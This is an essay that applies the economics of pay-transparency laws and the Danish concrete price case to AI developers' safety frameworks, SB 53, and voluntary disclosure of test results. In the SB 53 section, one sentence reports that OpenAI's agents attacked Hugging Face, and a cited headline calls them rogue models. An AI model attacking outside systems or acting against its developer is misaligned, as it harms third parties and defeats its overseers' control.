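Disclosure outside the firm, like Buffer's salary formula, can affect wages differently because it lets workers compare employers. Besides the horizontal transparency that lowered average wages, Cullen identifies vertical transparency, which shows what people at other levels of seniority in the same firm earn. A third type, cross-firm transparency, shows what other employers pay, usually through salary ranges in job advertisements.

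Vertical transparency seems mainly to affect how hard people work. In a study at a large commercial bank that Cullen describes, employees underestimated their bosses' pay by 14 percent on average. For every 10 percent that new information raised their estimate, they worked 1.5 percent more hours and made 1.1 percent more sales. Learning that colleagues at their own level earned more than expected had the opposite effect. Employees can hope to earn a boss's salary, but only if hard work leads to promotion. In Sierra Leone's health ministry, workers who came to expect a bigger raise on promotion made more home visits where promotion depended on merit, and fewer where it didn't. Both studies measured how workers reacted while employers' pay policies stayed the same, so they show direct effects.

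Cross-firm transparency matters because workers know little about pay elsewhere. One survey in Cullen's review found that only 23 percent of recent American hires had a clear idea of a job's pay when they first interviewed for it. Another found that low-paid German workers underestimated what they could earn at other firms. An employer can underpay someone who believes that other jobs pay just as badly. Slovakia began requiring pay in all job advertisements in 2018, and people hired afterwards earned about 3 percent more than people hired before. But the law covered the whole country, so researchers could not use a region without it to estimate how much wages would have risen anyway. American state laws allow a better comparison.

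### What the American laws did to wages

Colorado's law, the first in the United States, took effect on January 1, 2021. Arnold, Quach and Taska (2025) studied it in *The Impact of Pay Transparency in Job Postings on the Labor Market* with a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in Colorado with the change in other states over the same period. Their data include job advertisements from more than 45,000 websites. The share of Colorado advertisements that stated pay rose from about 35 percent in 2020 to almost 70 percent a year after the law took effect, while the share in other states changed little. The law's estimated effect was an increase of about 30 percentage points.

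Average advertised pay could rise simply because well-paid jobs had started to show their salaries. The researchers therefore followed the same occupation at the same employer in the same county, using jobs that had advertised pay both before and after the law. Advertised pay for these jobs rose by 3.6 percent relative to other states. A looser comparison, which let different kinds of jobs into the average, gave 7.3 percent.

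Workers' actual earnings rose by less. Salaries that workers reported to Glassdoor rose by 1.3 percent, and by 1.8 percent among new hires. Arnold and colleagues also used payroll records covering about 97 percent of American workers, and found that earnings rose by 1.3 percent across ten state and local laws when each industry in each county counted equally. When they gave more weight to industries and counties with more workers, which is closer to the effect on an average worker, the estimate fell to 0.9 percent and its margin of error included zero.

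They found no effect on pay dispersion (how widely pay varies) within firms or within occupations. They had too little data to compare people doing the same job at the same firm, where they would most expect pay gaps to close. They also found no fall in employment and could rule out one larger than about 1 percent.

*Effects of Pay Transparency Laws on the Labor Market* (He and Upmanyu, 2026) compares Colorado, along with California and Washington, whose laws took effect in January 2023, with twelve states that already protected workers who discuss their pay. Workers in both groups could therefore learn about coworkers' wages, and the groups differed mainly in what workers could learn about pay at other employers. The share of job advertisements stating pay rose by 24.67 percentage points. Wages in a large census survey rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percent, depending on the sample and controls.

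| Measure of pay | Where | Estimated rise | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | Colorado | 3.6% | Arnold and colleagues |
| Pay reported to Glassdoor | Colorado | 1.3% | Arnold and colleagues |
| Payroll records | Colorado | 1.4% | Arnold and colleagues |
| Payroll records | Ten state and local laws | 1.3% | Arnold and colleagues |
| Advertised pay | Colorado | 3.8% | He and Upmanyu |
| Advertised pay | California and Washington | 3.6% | He and Upmanyu |
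| Census survey | Colorado | 3.2–4.4% | He and Upmanyu |
| Census survey | California and Washington | 0.6–1.3% | He and Upmanyu |
| Census survey | All three states | 1.2–1.7% | He and Upmanyu |

Both studies found that wages rose, but their estimates of how much differ, even for the same law in the same state. He and Upmanyu suggest that wages rose more in Colorado than in California and Washington because Colorado's law took effect while employers were competing hard for staff after the pandemic, whereas hiring had slowed by the time the other two laws took effect in 2023. This may be right, but it doesn't explain why their estimate for Colorado is more than twice the one from payroll records. Advertised pay is also a poor guide to earnings, since in California and Washington it rose almost as much as in Colorado, while earnings rose far less. An increase of one or two percent seems the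 most reasonable estimate. Because one study covers only three states and the other covers mostly recent laws, the evidence that wages rose is stronger than the evidence for how much they rose.

Lawmakers hoped to narrow the gender pay gap. He and Upmanyu found that men's wages rose by 1.8 percent, while women's rose by 0.5 percent, an increase statistically indistinguishable from zero. They treat this as only suggestive, but point out that men can read the advertisements too, so the gap narrows only if women gain more from the information.

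### Is competition between employers the reason?

A pay range in an advertisement can push wages in either direction, because the firm's existing employees can read it as well as job seekers. Arnold and colleagues describe both forces in a simple model. In a slightly condensed form, a firm sets the wage w for new hires so that

(v − w)/w = (1 + R × s)/e

Here v is what a worker's labor is worth to the firm, and e is roughly the percentage increase in new hires when the wage rises 1 percent. R is the number of existing employees per new hire, and s is how much each existing employee's pay rises when the firm pays new hires one dollar more.

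Suppose v is $60 an hour. If nobody can see what the firm pays, s is 0, and with e at 3 the firm pays $45. Once firms post their pay, job seekers can find the better offers, which might raise e to 5. That alone would raise the wage to $50. But suppose the firm has four existing employees for each new hire, and each of them gets 25 cents more for every extra dollar the new hire is paid. Paying a new hire one dollar more now costs the firm two dollars, and the wage falls to about $43.

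If a firm has always posted its pay, its employees could already read its advertisements, so s stays at 0.25 and only e changes. Its wage rises from $36 to about $43. If competition is driving wages up, pay should therefore rise even at firms that had nothing new to disclose.

Advertised pay did rise, though perhaps by less than the headline 3.6 percent. That figure comes from occupations in which a firm had already been advertising pay, but one occupation code can cover several jobs, and the firm may have newly disclosed pay for some of them. When Arnold and colleagues matched advertisements by exact job title, the rise was 2.2 percent. Among employers that had stated pay in every advertisement in 2020, it was 0.9 percent, compared with 6.1 percent among the rest. The 0.9 percent rise is still statistically significant and is the study's cleanest evidence for competition.

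Two other tests provide weaker evidence. The researchers found no significant difference in actual wage growth between firms that had been open about pay and firms that had been secretive, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of three percentage points, which is larger than the overall effect. They also found that advertised pay rose more in occupations where disclosure rose more, by 1.35 percent for every 10-percentage-point increase in disclosure. But many of these were white-collar occupations, in which Colorado employers may have had other reasons to raise pay.

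Neither American study observed where people applied for jobs, which is a central step in the explanation. The Slovak evidence gives that step a little support, since job seekers there applied across more sectors and job titles once they could see pay.

Employers can read one another's advertisements too, and could in principle use them to hold wages down together. Cullen reports a survey of 1,630 American employers in which a third said they used other firms' posted ranges to set their own. She also describes a study of a payroll company's tool that showed market pay to employers but not to workers. Pay for new hires in the same position varied about a quarter less among the firms that used it, and average wages rose by 1 to 2 percent. Arnold and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study as finding no effect on average wages. Neither account suggests that employers used the tool to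 push pay down.

### How employers avoided disclosing pay

Researchers linked to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that about 24 percent of job advertisements covered by four early pay transparency laws still omitted pay in January 2025 (*Do Employers Comply with Pay Transparency Requirements in Job Postings?*, Liberty Street Economics, 2025). Because very small firms are exempt, the researchers first estimated what share of advertisements came from firms large enough for the laws to apply. They couldn't tell whether the employers that omitted pay were unaware of the rules or ignoring them.

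The pattern in Colorado suggests that some of the noncompliance was deliberate. Large employers often stated pay for some jobs and not for others. Arnold and colleagues found that about 65 percent of advertisements in the lowest-paid tenth of occupations stated pay in 2021, compared with less than half in the best-paid tenth. Employers probably risked fines because they valued the freedom to bargain with expensive recruits. The risk was also small. Colorado can fine an employer $500 to $10,000 for each advertisement, but by October 2024 it had received 1,747 complaints and collected $238,000, or about $136 per complaint. It has since obtained larger sums, including $298,000 from the healthcare company DaVita in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *How Colorado Sparked a Global Push for Salary Transparency* (2026).

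Employers can also comply without revealing much by posting a very wide range. Colorado requires them to post the range they genuinely expect to pay, and its labor department says they can't advertise both janitors and accountants at $30,000 to $100,000 unless they might really pay those amounts. To check for wide ranges, He and Upmanyu built an index that scores an exact wage as 1 and a missing wage as 0. A range scores less the wider it is, so $80,000 to $120,000 scores 0.8. After the laws, the index rose by 21 percentage points, nearly as much as the share of advertisements stating any pay, which rose by 25 points. Employers became less likely to state an exact wage, but wide ranges weren't a general response. Hatton, McKeever and Nitschke (2024), in *Pay Transparency is the Law. Is It Being Broken?*, found that ranges in Colorado had narrowed. Wide ranges may discourage women from applying,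 according to a Cornell study covered in SHRM's *Wide Salary Ranges May Undermine Pay Transparency Goals*.

The most visible tactic was to exclude Coloradans from jobs. In June 2021, The Colorado Sun (2021) reported on a website where volunteers had collected 193 such listings from 98 companies, including one for a remote engineer who could work anywhere in the country "with the exception of Colorado." One reason was proprietary cost. In SHRM's *Some Employers Are Excluding Colorado Applicants for Remote Work*, the employment lawyer Emily Hobbs says some employers may have feared that competitors would use the salary figures to poach their staff.

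Colorado closed the gap within weeks by extending its pay disclosure rule to remote jobs that people could do from anywhere. Under guidance of July 21, 2021, described in *Colorado Revises Guidance on Job Posting Requirements* (Muhleisen, Zwisler and Chacon, 2021), a company with even one employee in Colorado had to state pay for these jobs, whether or not it accepted Coloradans. Other large states then passed similar laws, which made excluding residents less practical. The boycott was probably small anyway. The state's job board listed more than 30,000 remote jobs at the time, and Arnold and colleagues found no fall in the number of advertisements in Colorado, although their estimate could miss a drop of up to about 6 percent.

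### Danish concrete: when published prices went up

Publishing prices in the Danish market for ready-mixed concrete seems to have hurt the builders it was meant to help. Producers posted official list prices but gave many customers confidential discounts averaging roughly 25 to 30 percent. Denmark's Competition Council thought builders would bargain harder if they could see the real prices, so in October 1993 it decided to collect invoices from 18 production sites in three regions and publish what each site charged for two common grades of concrete.

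*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that average prices for these grades rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while consumer prices rose by about 2 percent. The timing was clearest around Aarhus, Denmark. The council published the January 1994 prices on April 8 and the April prices on July 5. Between April and July, prices at four competing plants rose by 20 to 25 percent. The plants had charged up to 30 percent more or less than their average, but by late 1995 they were within 2 to 4 percent of it and the largest discounts had disappeared.

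Albaek and colleagues think the council made tacit collusion easier. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. Secret discounts undermine this, since a seller can win customers before its rivals find out.

For example, suppose two firms each earn 10 per quarter while both charge a high price. A firm that secretly offers discounts earns 18 per quarter until its rival notices, after which both cut their prices for good and each earns 4 per quarter. Each firm values profit next quarter at 90 percent of profit now. Keeping the high price forever is then worth 100 today. If the rival takes eight quarters to notice, cheating is worth about 120, so the firm cheats. If the rival learns of the discounts from official statistics after two quarters, cheating is worth only about 67, so the firm keeps its price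 high. Disclosure could similarly help AI developers keep to a shared pace of development, and in that case the public might want the coordination to succeed.

By publishing figures from real invoices, the council gave each producer reliable information about its rivals' prices, which the producers could hardly have arranged to share themselves. A firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them to its trade association, and the council would probably have objected to an industry scheme for sharing prices.

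Other causes could have contributed, especially the recovery in Danish construction after a recession that ended in mid-1993. Concrete production rose by almost 20 percent in 1994 but was still below its 1991 level. Capacity shortages are an unlikely explanation, because in 1987 producers made over 50 percent more concrete than in 1994 while using only about 41 percent of their production capacity and 62 percent of their delivery capacity. Wages and energy prices were flat, and the price of cement, the main ingredient, fell.

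The regional pattern also fits collusion. Prices rose most around Aarhus, where the council published prices for nearly all the competing plants. They rose less in Copenhagen, where the published prices covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much.

Still, Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 and none from regions where prices were not published. The council had some earlier figures but refused to release them. Producers may have been charging unusually low prices at the end of the recession, in which case part of the rise was a return to normal. The average price of all Danish concrete rose much less than prices for the published grades. This supports the idea that publication mattered, but it also means that builders' total costs rose by less than the headline figure. The evidence is good but circumstantial.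 The council itself lost faith in the policy and stopped publishing in December 1996, noting that list prices and real prices had converged only because real prices had risen. Albaek and colleagues also cite research showing that American rail freight rates for grain rose after Congress made the terms of individual contracts public.

### Why job seekers gained and builders lost

Both policies showed competitors and customers the same figures, but they differed in what each group could do with them. A job seeker who sees a better offer can apply for it, and an employer that wants to keep its staff has to respond. Danish builders could also look for a better offer, but usually fewer than five plants were close enough to deliver to them, and those plants could monitor one another's prices. Once the plants all charged nearly the same price, builders could save little by switching.

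The Danish and Colorado disclosures also covered different kinds of figures. Concrete list prices were already public, but sellers still gave discounts, which became visible only when invoices were published. An advertised salary range is more like a list price, because an employer can quietly pay a good recruit more. Employers that wanted to hold wages down together would have trouble telling who was cheating, especially in a labor market with thousands of firms. The effect of disclosure therefore depends on whose choices become visible, who sees them, and how those who see them can respond. If a state published the actual salaries of nurses in a town with three hospitals, the nurses might lose out as the Danish builders did, rather than gain as Colorado's job seekers did.

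## From pay to AI: what carries over, and why public safety promises may shrink

Like the hospitals in that town, frontier developers are few and can follow what the others publish. But a developer also resembles a single employer with many workers, because it deals with many customers and governments, each of which would like the best terms any of them has obtained. If the developer has to publish what it agrees to do for one of them, it may not agree at all, just as an employer may refuse a raise it would have granted in secret.

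| | Pay inside a firm | AI safety promises |
|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | The employer, or coworkers who talk | The developer |
| What they disclose | A wage | A plan in the developer's own words, and test results |
| Who sees it | Coworkers in similar jobs | Customers, regulators, rivals and the public |
| Who can demand the same | Each coworker, from the same employer | Other customers and governments, from the developer and from its rivals |

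The comparison is imperfect. Pay laws affect thousands of employers, few of which can change the market alone, whereas one AI developer's promise can become the model for a law that binds its rivals. Weak safeguards can also hurt people who never dealt with the developer, while a low wage hurts the worker who earns it. And a serious accident at one developer could lead to public anger and new rules that affect all of them.

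A wage is only a term of a deal. Safety disclosures also contain terms, such as a promise to test a model before release, but they reveal how good the product is too. Disclosing good quality can win customers, as it did for Alder and Birch, and the wage-bargaining model doesn't include this effect. An employer also can't easily dispute that it pays someone $30 an hour, while a developer writes its own danger thresholds, chooses many of the tests and judges the results.

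The demand effect, in which an employer resists one raise because others will ask for it, has the closest AI counterpart. I see no convincing counterpart to the supply effect, in which workers open with low demands to secure the job, because a regulator doesn't risk losing a job by asking for too much. Research cited by Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson finds that unions delay their contract offers to learn from other negotiations. A regulator might similarly wait to see what a developer concedes elsewhere, but waiting gives it no reason to ask for less. The rise in wages when employers had to advertise pay has a looser counterpart, which depends on buyers who care about safety and can switch developers. The size of the wage effects can't be used to estimate the size of any change in safeguards.

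### A toy model of a published concession

Suppose a hospital group asks a developer to let the group's own experts test each new model before release. Agreeing is worth v to the developer, mostly because it wins the contract, and costs c in staff time and delay. There are n parties in all who would like this access, including banks, ministries and foreign regulators. Each of the others has a chance t of learning about the arrangement and demanding it too, in which case the developer has to agree. The developer therefore grants the hospital group's request only if

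v ≥ c(1 + t(n − 1))

Suppose v = 3, c = 1 and n = 5, which are invented figures. If the arrangement stays secret, t is 0, the cost is 1 and the developer gains 2. The expected cost rises to 2 at t = 0.25 and to 3 at t = 0.5, where it equals the benefit, so the developer refuses if t is any higher.

Up to that point, disclosure raises the expected number of parties with access to the safeguard, from one under secrecy to two at t = 0.25 and three at t = 0.5. Just beyond 0.5, the number drops to zero, and the hospital group loses the access it would have had under secrecy. The developer would refuse once t exceeded 0.1 if 21 parties were interested instead of five, and would never refuse if only three were.

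The model applies only to safeguards that cost more as more parties ask for them. Hosting outside testers fits this condition, but a filter that blocks dangerous requests costs about the same to build for one customer as for fifty. The model also assumes that the other parties bring the developer little in return. If each brought a contract worth 3, the developer would be willing to repeat the offer.

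An employer that grants a raise doesn't oblige other employers to follow, but governments can extend a demand made of one AI developer to the whole industry. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that regulators find it much easier to require what some developers already do. Holden Karnofsky helped to develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, partly to give lawmakers practices to build on, and later led a rewrite of the framework at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The chance that lawmakers will copy a developer's safeguards gives it a reason not to volunteer them if it wants to avoid regulation, but a reason to go first if it wants its rivals to bear the same burden.

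Disclosure can also discourage concessions that weaken safety. Anthropic filters requests that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and some customers ask for exemptions. Since the company published a report on these safeguards in 2025, Karnofsky writes, staff weighing an exemption or another change have often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. The developer has a similar reason to refuse here, though it worries more about justifying itself in public than about copycat requests.

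In Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson's model, transparency has little effect on wages where an employer already posts one wage for everybody. This suggests a limit to the argument here, because a published safety framework also offers everybody the same terms, and the largest developers published theirs before any law required it. The toy model therefore fits private arrangements with particular customers, governments and testers better than it fits the frameworks. It is still conjecture because it uses invented figures rather than observed refusals.

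### When a law enforces a developer's own promises

The bigger change for the frameworks themselves is that SB 53 makes a large developer liable for breaking its own framework. Suppose a precise promise, never to release a certain kind of model without a certain safeguard, is worth 3 to a developer in public trust. A vague promise to use appropriate safeguards is worth 2, and nobody could prove that the developer had broken it. The developer expects to break the precise promise one time in five. If a breach causes only embarrassment, a loss of 2, the precise promise is worth 2.6 on balance and the developer makes it. If a law raises the loss from a breach to 8, the precise promise is worth only 1.4 and the developer prefers the vague one.

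But people also have more reason to believe a promise that a court can enforce. If this raises the value of the precise promise from 3 to 4, the promise is worth 2.4 after subtracting the expected loss from a breach, and the developer makes it after all. In the pay model, a mandate similarly helped employers by making their promise of openness believable. Enforcement therefore produces vaguer promises if it adds more to the developer's risk than to its credibility.

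The legal risk under SB 53 is limited. The maximum penalty for a violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue, so a violation would hurt the developer mainly through the lawsuit and the publicity. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

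Developers can also avoid the risk easily. While the state bills were still drafts, Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, observed that developers would keep significant freedom over what to put in a framework and how to word it. SB 53 limits this freedom by requiring frameworks to cover ten subjects, but a developer can cover all ten without promising anything very demanding.

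An early dispute over compliance with SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's own safety framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said in the system card that this was its first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the special safeguards against deception and sabotage that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some experts questioned whether the company had properly put the same safeguards in place for internal use, according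 to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

The ambiguous wording gave OpenAI a defense that clearer wording might not have. OpenAI wrote the framework before SB 53 passed, so it can't have chosen the wording in response to the law, but other developers can learn from the episode. They may also notice that OpenAI exposed itself to the accusation by being cautious. If it had rated a borderline model below the threshold, the framework would not have called for the disputed safeguards.

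Anthropic and OpenAI have separated their legal duties from their voluntary promises. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary, even where it went beyond the law's requirements or differed from them. OpenAI (2026) published a similar document in May and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

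This arrangement may protect ambitious promises, because a company can make them without creating enforceable duties, but it may also make them easier to drop. Neither announcement mentions liability as a reason for the split. The law still covers the voluntary documents to some extent, since SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them.

### How three frameworks changed

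The table lists the main changes at three developers, with SB 53 for comparison.

| Date | Document | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Commits the company to pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Widens an exception tied to rivals' conduct and makes testing rules less specific |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Adds an exception tied to rivals' conduct, and new reports on safeguards |
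| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Drops protection against sophisticated insiders from the current security standard |
| September 22, 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Describes risk assessment in more detail |
| September 29, 2025 | SB 53 | Governor signs the law |
| January 1, 2026 | SB 53 | Law takes effect |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Drops the pause commitment and adds regular risk reports and public goals |
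| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Adds earlier warning thresholds and tighter security |

Anthropic's policy changed the most. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) traces how the policy's exception tied to rivals' behavior grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From 2024 it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In the 2026 version, instead of promising strong safeguards that it may weaken if rivals fall short, Anthropic promises a lower level and will add more if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic had also committed, for later stages, to security good enough to stop a hostile government from stealing its models, which is now a recommendation for the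 whole industry. It did not lower any safeguards already in place.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern models powerful enough to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their safety, delaying if necessary. Third, when a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

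These clauses make rivals' disclosures more valuable, because Anthropic has to match their safeguards only once it has evidence about them. But a single secretive competitor can keep the second clause from applying. Karnofsky expects little good or harm from the clauses as written and says it is very hard for Anthropic to know the state of its competitors' safeguards.

OpenAI's 2025 revision was more mixed. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not increase. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. But OpenAI promised to report on its safeguards and gave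 more attention to models that might act against their developer's wishes during internal use.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, expanded its safety promises in 2026. Its framework had required action mainly when a model could cause "severe" harm. Version 3.1 adds thresholds for "significant" harm and stronger protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the research organization GovAI, calls the new version a meaningful improvement but finds some of its language vague. For biological and similar weapons, the new threshold differs from the old one only in the word "significant", which the framework doesn't clearly distinguish from "severe", so not all of the new promises are easy to check.

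Google DeepMind also refers to rivals in its framework, though more loosely. It acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

The longer record gives little support to the idea that SB 53 made Anthropic more cautious about what it promised, although Anthropic dropped the commitment less than eight weeks after the law took effect. By the time Newsom signed the law (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation*, 2025), Anthropic had already widened its exception for rivals and OpenAI had added one. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, seven months before the signing. Anthropic had also put its legal duties in a separate document before it released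 version 3.0, so it had less reason to weaken the voluntary one for fear of a lawsuit. Google DeepMind strengthened its framework under the same law.

Companies may have expected enforcement, since lawmakers in California and Europe were already working on rules for frontier models in 2024. The dates therefore neither rule out a legal effect nor provide evidence for one.

Competition is a better-supported explanation, partly because Anthropic gave it publicly. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while the others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

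In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but neither those tests nor a long laboratory trial showed that the risk was high. Some of the safeguards it would need at later stages were ones that no company could put in place alone. RAND, a research organization, considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

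A company has an interest in describing a retreat as realism, and not everyone accepts this account. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the old policy bound the company, without adding that this depended on its rivals. Karnofsky disputes that the policy was ever an unconditional promise, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression.

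Karnofsky's most useful evidence is about how the old commitment affected Anthropic's judgment of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop development. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He expects the new risk reports to be more honest because a bad finding no longer has such drastic consequences.

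This is one insider defending his own decision, but the incentive is easy to believe, and it creates a problem for lawmakers. If a law enforces a strict promise and relies on the developer to report when the promise applies, the developer has a stronger reason to report that it doesn't. Weaker promises may lead to more candid disclosures, and the public then has to decide what to do about them.

### Does public comparison raise weak frameworks?

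The opposing argument is that publication lets outsiders compare developers and shame those that fall behind. Anthropic hoped for this in 2023 and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, although Google DeepMind published its first version only in May 2024. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twenty companies had promised to publish such policies under an agreement made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and that twelve companies had done so by December 2025. Voluntary pressure had therefore produced many frameworks but left at least eight promises unfulfilled, and a mandate can reach companies that ignore such pressure.

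Frameworks have also changed what developers build. Karnofsky believes Anthropic, without its public policy, would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for weapons, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. Anthropic says some other companies have since adopted similar filters.

Independent assessors have seen developers' safety plans improve, but from a low base. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who rates developers' safety work for the project AI Lab Watch, called most of their plans "inadequate, barely better than nothing" in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. AI Lab Watch's own review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the new version clearly better than the old one but too vague about safeguards to be much of a commitment. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic's rewrite but became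 more positive, mainly because of its risk reports, though they note that Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

These are separate judgments by reviewers who use different standards, so they don't show whether the weakest developers are catching up or whether criticism caused the improvements. A stronger test would be whether a low rating leads a company to change what the reviewer criticized. For example, Google DeepMind's reviewer wanted the company to publish risk reports like Anthropic's and to say when it would consult outside experts.

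Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it thought the law would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their practices as competition grew. Anthropic made its own change publicly in February 2026, with an official announcement and a long defense from Karnofsky, and drew detailed criticism. The publicity made Anthropic explain itself but did not make it keep the commitment. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding risk reports in return.

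Karnofsky answers that developers should compete on the content of their reports, because a company can copy another's policy and then write perfunctory reports under it. Comparing developers probably works best for safeguards that outsiders can see and rivals can copy cheaply. These are also the safeguards that Anthropic has promised to try to match. A pause in development is visible, but it is about the most expensive safeguard a developer can offer, and rivals gain more by continuing development than by pausing too.

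## Withholding results, not testing and avoiding the duty

Test results are much easier to hide than a pause in development, because at first only the developer knows them. A developer with reassuring results has good reason to publish them even if no law requires it. A mandate matters most for developers that would otherwise have withheld their results, and they can respond by testing less or by making sure the duty doesn't apply to them.

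### Why silence should unravel

Suppose each developer's model has a safety score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely, and customers pay an amount equal to the score they expect. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it for free. If every developer stayed silent, customers would expect a score of 0.5, so developers with higher scores would gain by publishing. The silent developers would then average 0.25, which gives those scoring between 0.25 and 0.5 a reason to publish too. Each further round halves the silent developers' average, until only a developer with the lowest possible score has nothing to gain by publishing. Customers can then infer that a silent developer scored 0.

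Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unraveling. If it worked perfectly, a mandate would be pointless, because everyone would already know what it would reveal.

Full voluntary disclosure requires that developers can prove their results at no cost, and that customers know a developer has results, notice when it doesn't publish them and draw the right conclusion. Real markets often don't meet these conditions. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research on food labels in which makers of healthier products tended to disclose nutrition facts voluntarily and makers of less healthy ones often did not. Mandatory labels then changed what people bought.

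### When publishing is costly

In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed how a proprietary cost stops the unraveling. Suppose publishing costs a developer c, because rivals learn something from the report. A developer with score q then earns q − c if it publishes. If every developer below some cutoff t stays silent, customers pay each silent developer the group's average, t/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff earns the same either way, so

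t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

With c = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.4. The lowest-scoring 40 percent of developers stay silent, and customers pay each of them 0.2. That price matches the group's average quality, but customers can't tell a model that scores 0.35 from one that scores 0.05. If c is 0.5 or more, no developer gains by publishing.

A mandate would have these effects on three developers when c = 0.2:

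| Score | Earnings without a mandate | Earnings with a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 (silent) | −0.15 |
| 0.35 | 0.20 (silent) | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 (publishes) | 0.40 |

Under the mandate, customers learn every score. Developers scoring above 0.4 would have published anyway, so the law changes nothing for them. The others lose an average of 0.2, the cost of publishing, because the price customers paid them already matched their average score. A developer scoring below 0.2 would lose money by releasing its model. It could make the model safer, abandon it or use it only inside the company, where California's SB 53 doesn't require a public report.

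In this example, the developers that withhold results are always the worst ones. That would no longer hold if publishing hurt the most advanced developers most, as they may have more to teach their rivals.

### Why a developer might test less

The discussion so far has assumed that developers know their scores. But developers choose whether to test, and one that must publish whatever it finds has less to gain from testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modeled firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products do. In the model, customers can't see whether a firm has tested, but they know how common dangerous products are.

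A simple example shows how a mandate can backfire. Suppose a developer sells an AI tool that costs nothing to supply. It has 100 potential customers, who value the tool at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100. The tool is equally likely to be harmless or to cause each user $40 of damage, which the developer doesn't have to pay for. Each customer will pay up to the tool's value to them minus the damage they expect, and the developer sets the price that maximizes its profit.

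| What customers believe | Expected damage | Price | Buyers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is harmless | $0 | $50 | 50 | $2,500 |
| Nobody has tested the tool | $20 | $40 | 40 | $1,600 |
| The tool is harmful | $40 | $30 | 30 | $900 |

A test that reveals the truth costs $120. Under a mandate, the developer would have to publish either result, so testing would bring it $2,500 or $900, an average of $1,700. That is only $100 more than it earns without a test, which is less than the test costs, so it doesn't test. Customers know that it would have had to publish any result, so they take its silence to mean that it has none.

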